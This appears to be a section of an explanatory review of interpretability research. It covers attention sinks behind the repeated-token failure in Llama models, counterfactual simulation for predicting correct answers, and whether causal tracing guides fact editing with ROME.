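Large language models can fail at the seemingly trivial task of repeating one word. After many repetitions, they may drift into unrelated text. In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT sometimes revealed memorized training data when this happened. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) traced the failure to the way models treat the first token of a text.

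An attention head's weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head. In that case, many heads, including induction heads that find no match, default to putting most of their weight on the first token, which has little effect on what they copy. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

Yona and colleagues found that Llama 2 creates the sink in two stages. At each position, heads in the first layer attend to earlier tokens, not the current one. The first token has none before it, so the heads can attend only to that token, and their output marks it as first. In an early MLP layer, a few "sink neurons" respond to this mark by adding very large values to the first token's residual stream, which makes later heads attend to it.

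A long run of one word produces the same mark in the wrong place. If a few ordinary words come before n copies of a word, a first-layer head at the last copy outputs roughly

w · (content of the earlier words) + (1 − w) · (content of the repeated word)

where w is the share of attention on the earlier words. With equal attention, five earlier words and 95 copies would give w = 0.05. As n grows, w approaches zero, and the output approaches what the head would produce if the word stood alone. But a word that stands alone is a first token. Yona and colleagues prove that the whole transformer's representation of the last copy converges in the same way. The sink neurons therefore respond to the copies, later heads pay them far too much attention, and the output goes astray.

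Ablating the sink neurons removed most of the unusually large values at both the first token and the repeated ones, which supports this account. Yona and colleagues found similar neurons in Llama 1, Llama 3 and Mistral, although the way the first layer marks the first token was specific to Llama 2. They also found that some words don't create sinks in Llama 2 when repeated, so something else must play a part.

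They then used the mechanism to find some inputs that activate the same neurons without exact repetition, which a filter that looks only for repeated words would miss. They didn't measure how often such inputs cause a failure, and they couldn't explain how the sinks lead the model to release training data.

Models need the sink at the first token to write fluently, so the patch leaves the sink neurons alone at that position. At every later position in the input, it replaces their activations with their values at the second token, where there is normally no sink. It also stops the neurons from creating new sinks while the model writes its answer.

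Yona and colleagues checked for side effects by running the original and patched models on five standard benchmarks. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.12 | +0.97 | −0.83 |
| HellaSwag | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.48 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.83 | +0.24 | −1.11 |
| WinoGrande | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.48 |
| AI2-ARC | +0.26 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

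They call the changes negligible, which seems fair for Llama 2. Mistral did worse on all five benchmarks, by an average of 0.7 points, and the paper gives no margins of error, so it is unclear whether this is chance. The benchmarks also provide little evidence of how the patch affects text with legitimate long repetitions, such as tables of data, where it would have the most to change.

The evidence that the patch works consists of examples of the models' output before and after it was applied. But unlike the corrections to GPT-2 medium and Llama 3.1, it can be applied without knowing the right answer. It also addresses a failure that people had found in widely used models. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove the underlying weakness, since any transformer of this kind will have trouble distinguishing a very long run of one token from a single token.

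### Predicting which answers are right

Each of these cases concerns one failure. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether known mechanisms help to predict more generally when a model's answer is right. They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- indirect-object sentences like the one about Mary and John
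- PriceTag, which asks whether an item's price lies between two given prices
- RAVEL, a test of factual knowledge
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- UnlearnHP, a test of following instructions

For each task, they started with prompts that the model usually answered correctly. They then made changes that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as rewording the prompt or adding typos. They kept the changes that lowered the model's accuracy, which gave ten settings in total.

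Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the intermediate step that its usual algorithm requires. For the indirect-object task, this step is working out whether the answer is the first or the second name. An existing search method had located the part of the residual stream that represents this information by looking for a part that changes the answer as expected when researchers swap it between prompts.

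Suppose a new prompt, in another language, has the second name as its answer. The researchers take the position signal from the model's run on this prompt and insert it into a familiar prompt that normally produces "Mary", the first name. If the output changes to "John", the signal works as it should. They repeat this with k familiar prompts:

score = number of familiar prompts that give the expected answer / k

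A high score means the model's answer to the new prompt is probably right. The method needs no examples of wrong answers, unlike the classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained on attribution graphs.

Huang and colleagues compared it with the model's confidence, measured by its output probabilities, and with probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows six of the ten settings. A score of 0.5 is the same as guessing, and 1 is perfect. Where a method has several versions, the table gives the best result.

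| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after the change | Output confidence | Probe elsewhere in the model | Probe on the known mechanism | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
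| RAVEL, worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, rewording | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten settings, and its average score was 13.84 per cent higher than that of earlier methods. Its lead over output confidence was less than one standard deviation on RAVEL in another language and on the reworded UnlearnHP prompts.

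The simpler methods were good enough on unchanged prompts. Confidence scored 0.810 on MMLU, compared with 0.785 for counterfactual simulation, and a probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on PriceTag, compared with 0.907. But the probe's score fell to 0.627 when the currency format changed, evidently because it had learned signs of a wrong answer that were specific to the original prompts.

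The two columns of probes use the same kind of classifier on different activations, so comparing them shows how much the location matters. Reading from the known mechanism helped on the indirect-object task and RAVEL in these settings, but not on MMLU or UnlearnHP, where researchers only partly understand the mechanism. When Huang and colleagues reworded the indirect-object prompts, however, probes on activations outside the mechanism scored higher (0.749) than probes on the mechanism (0.665).

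The method requires someone to propose the algorithm and often to specify how to read the answer. On PriceTag with a new currency format, a version that looked only at the first few output tokens scored 0.624. The method also needs many runs of the model for each answer. It works only after the model has processed the new prompt, so it is closer to checking an answer than to predicting one in advance, as the work on brackets did.

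Huang and colleagues also found that located representations that controlled the answer more reliably in swaps were usually better predictors of correctness. Some representations in early layers had strong effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right.

### Whether to edit a fact where it is stored

Two years earlier, researchers had found a larger gap between locating something in a model and changing it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, which changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer. They chose the layer with the help of causal tracing, which measures where a model carries information about a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing shows which layer to edit.

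Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers add random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle", the probability falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised)

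If restoring some layers raises the probability to 0.5, the effect is about 0.54, which suggests that those layers carry much of the information.

Hase and colleagues measured this for 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden, and repeated the edit at different layers. They scored each edit by how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

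Tracing effects are used to locate where a model stores a fact, but they did little to predict whether an edit at a given layer would succeed. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

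ROME succeeds so often at almost every layer that there is little variation for tracing to explain. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, so much of the variation must come from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the result also shows that ROME can change a fact by editing any one of many layers, including ones where tracing finds little information about that fact.

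Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing methods and other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained less of the variation in these experiments, 58.5 per cent on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most clearly when the edit closely imitated causal tracing by training the model to give the right answer despite the noise, but this kind of edit has little practical use. Results were similar when they measured success on rephrased prompts or checked for changes to related facts.

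They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in other layers. On this account, tracing shows where the model carries a fact, but editing the fact requires knowing where a change will alter the output. They don't dismiss tracing, which helped show that the last token of the subject, such as "Needle", is important. ROME works better when applied at that token. Their experiments cover two models and short English prompts about simple facts.

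The result also weakens a common argument for circuits. Researchers often locate a component, edit it and take the change in behaviour as evidence that they located it correctly. If editing other components works just as well, the change is little evidence of that. Researchers therefore need to test edits to other components too, as the study of CLIP did with random heads.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends using localization for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model. It argues that unlearning and editing become more robust when researchers choose what to change by identifying the mechanism. This is compatible with the GPT-J results, because causal tracing measures how much information a layer carries but doesn't explain what the layer does with it.

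The two sides also emphasize different measures of success. Hase and colleagues tested whether the answer changed immediately after an edit, including on rephrased prompts. An edit that overrides a fact would do well on this test even if the original fact remained in the weights, where later training might recover it. An edit to the mechanism that retrieves the fact might last longer, even if its immediate effect was no greater. To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would have to make equally strong edits in both places and then try to recover the fact.

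It is similarly unclear whether the patch for repeated words targets the only place where an edit would work, or the best one. Yona and colleagues used localization to choose a neuron, and editing it had the effect they wanted, which is evidence that using the mechanism helped them find a place where an edit works. But they don't report applying an equivalent patch at other layers, for example by limiting the attention that later heads give to repeated tokens.
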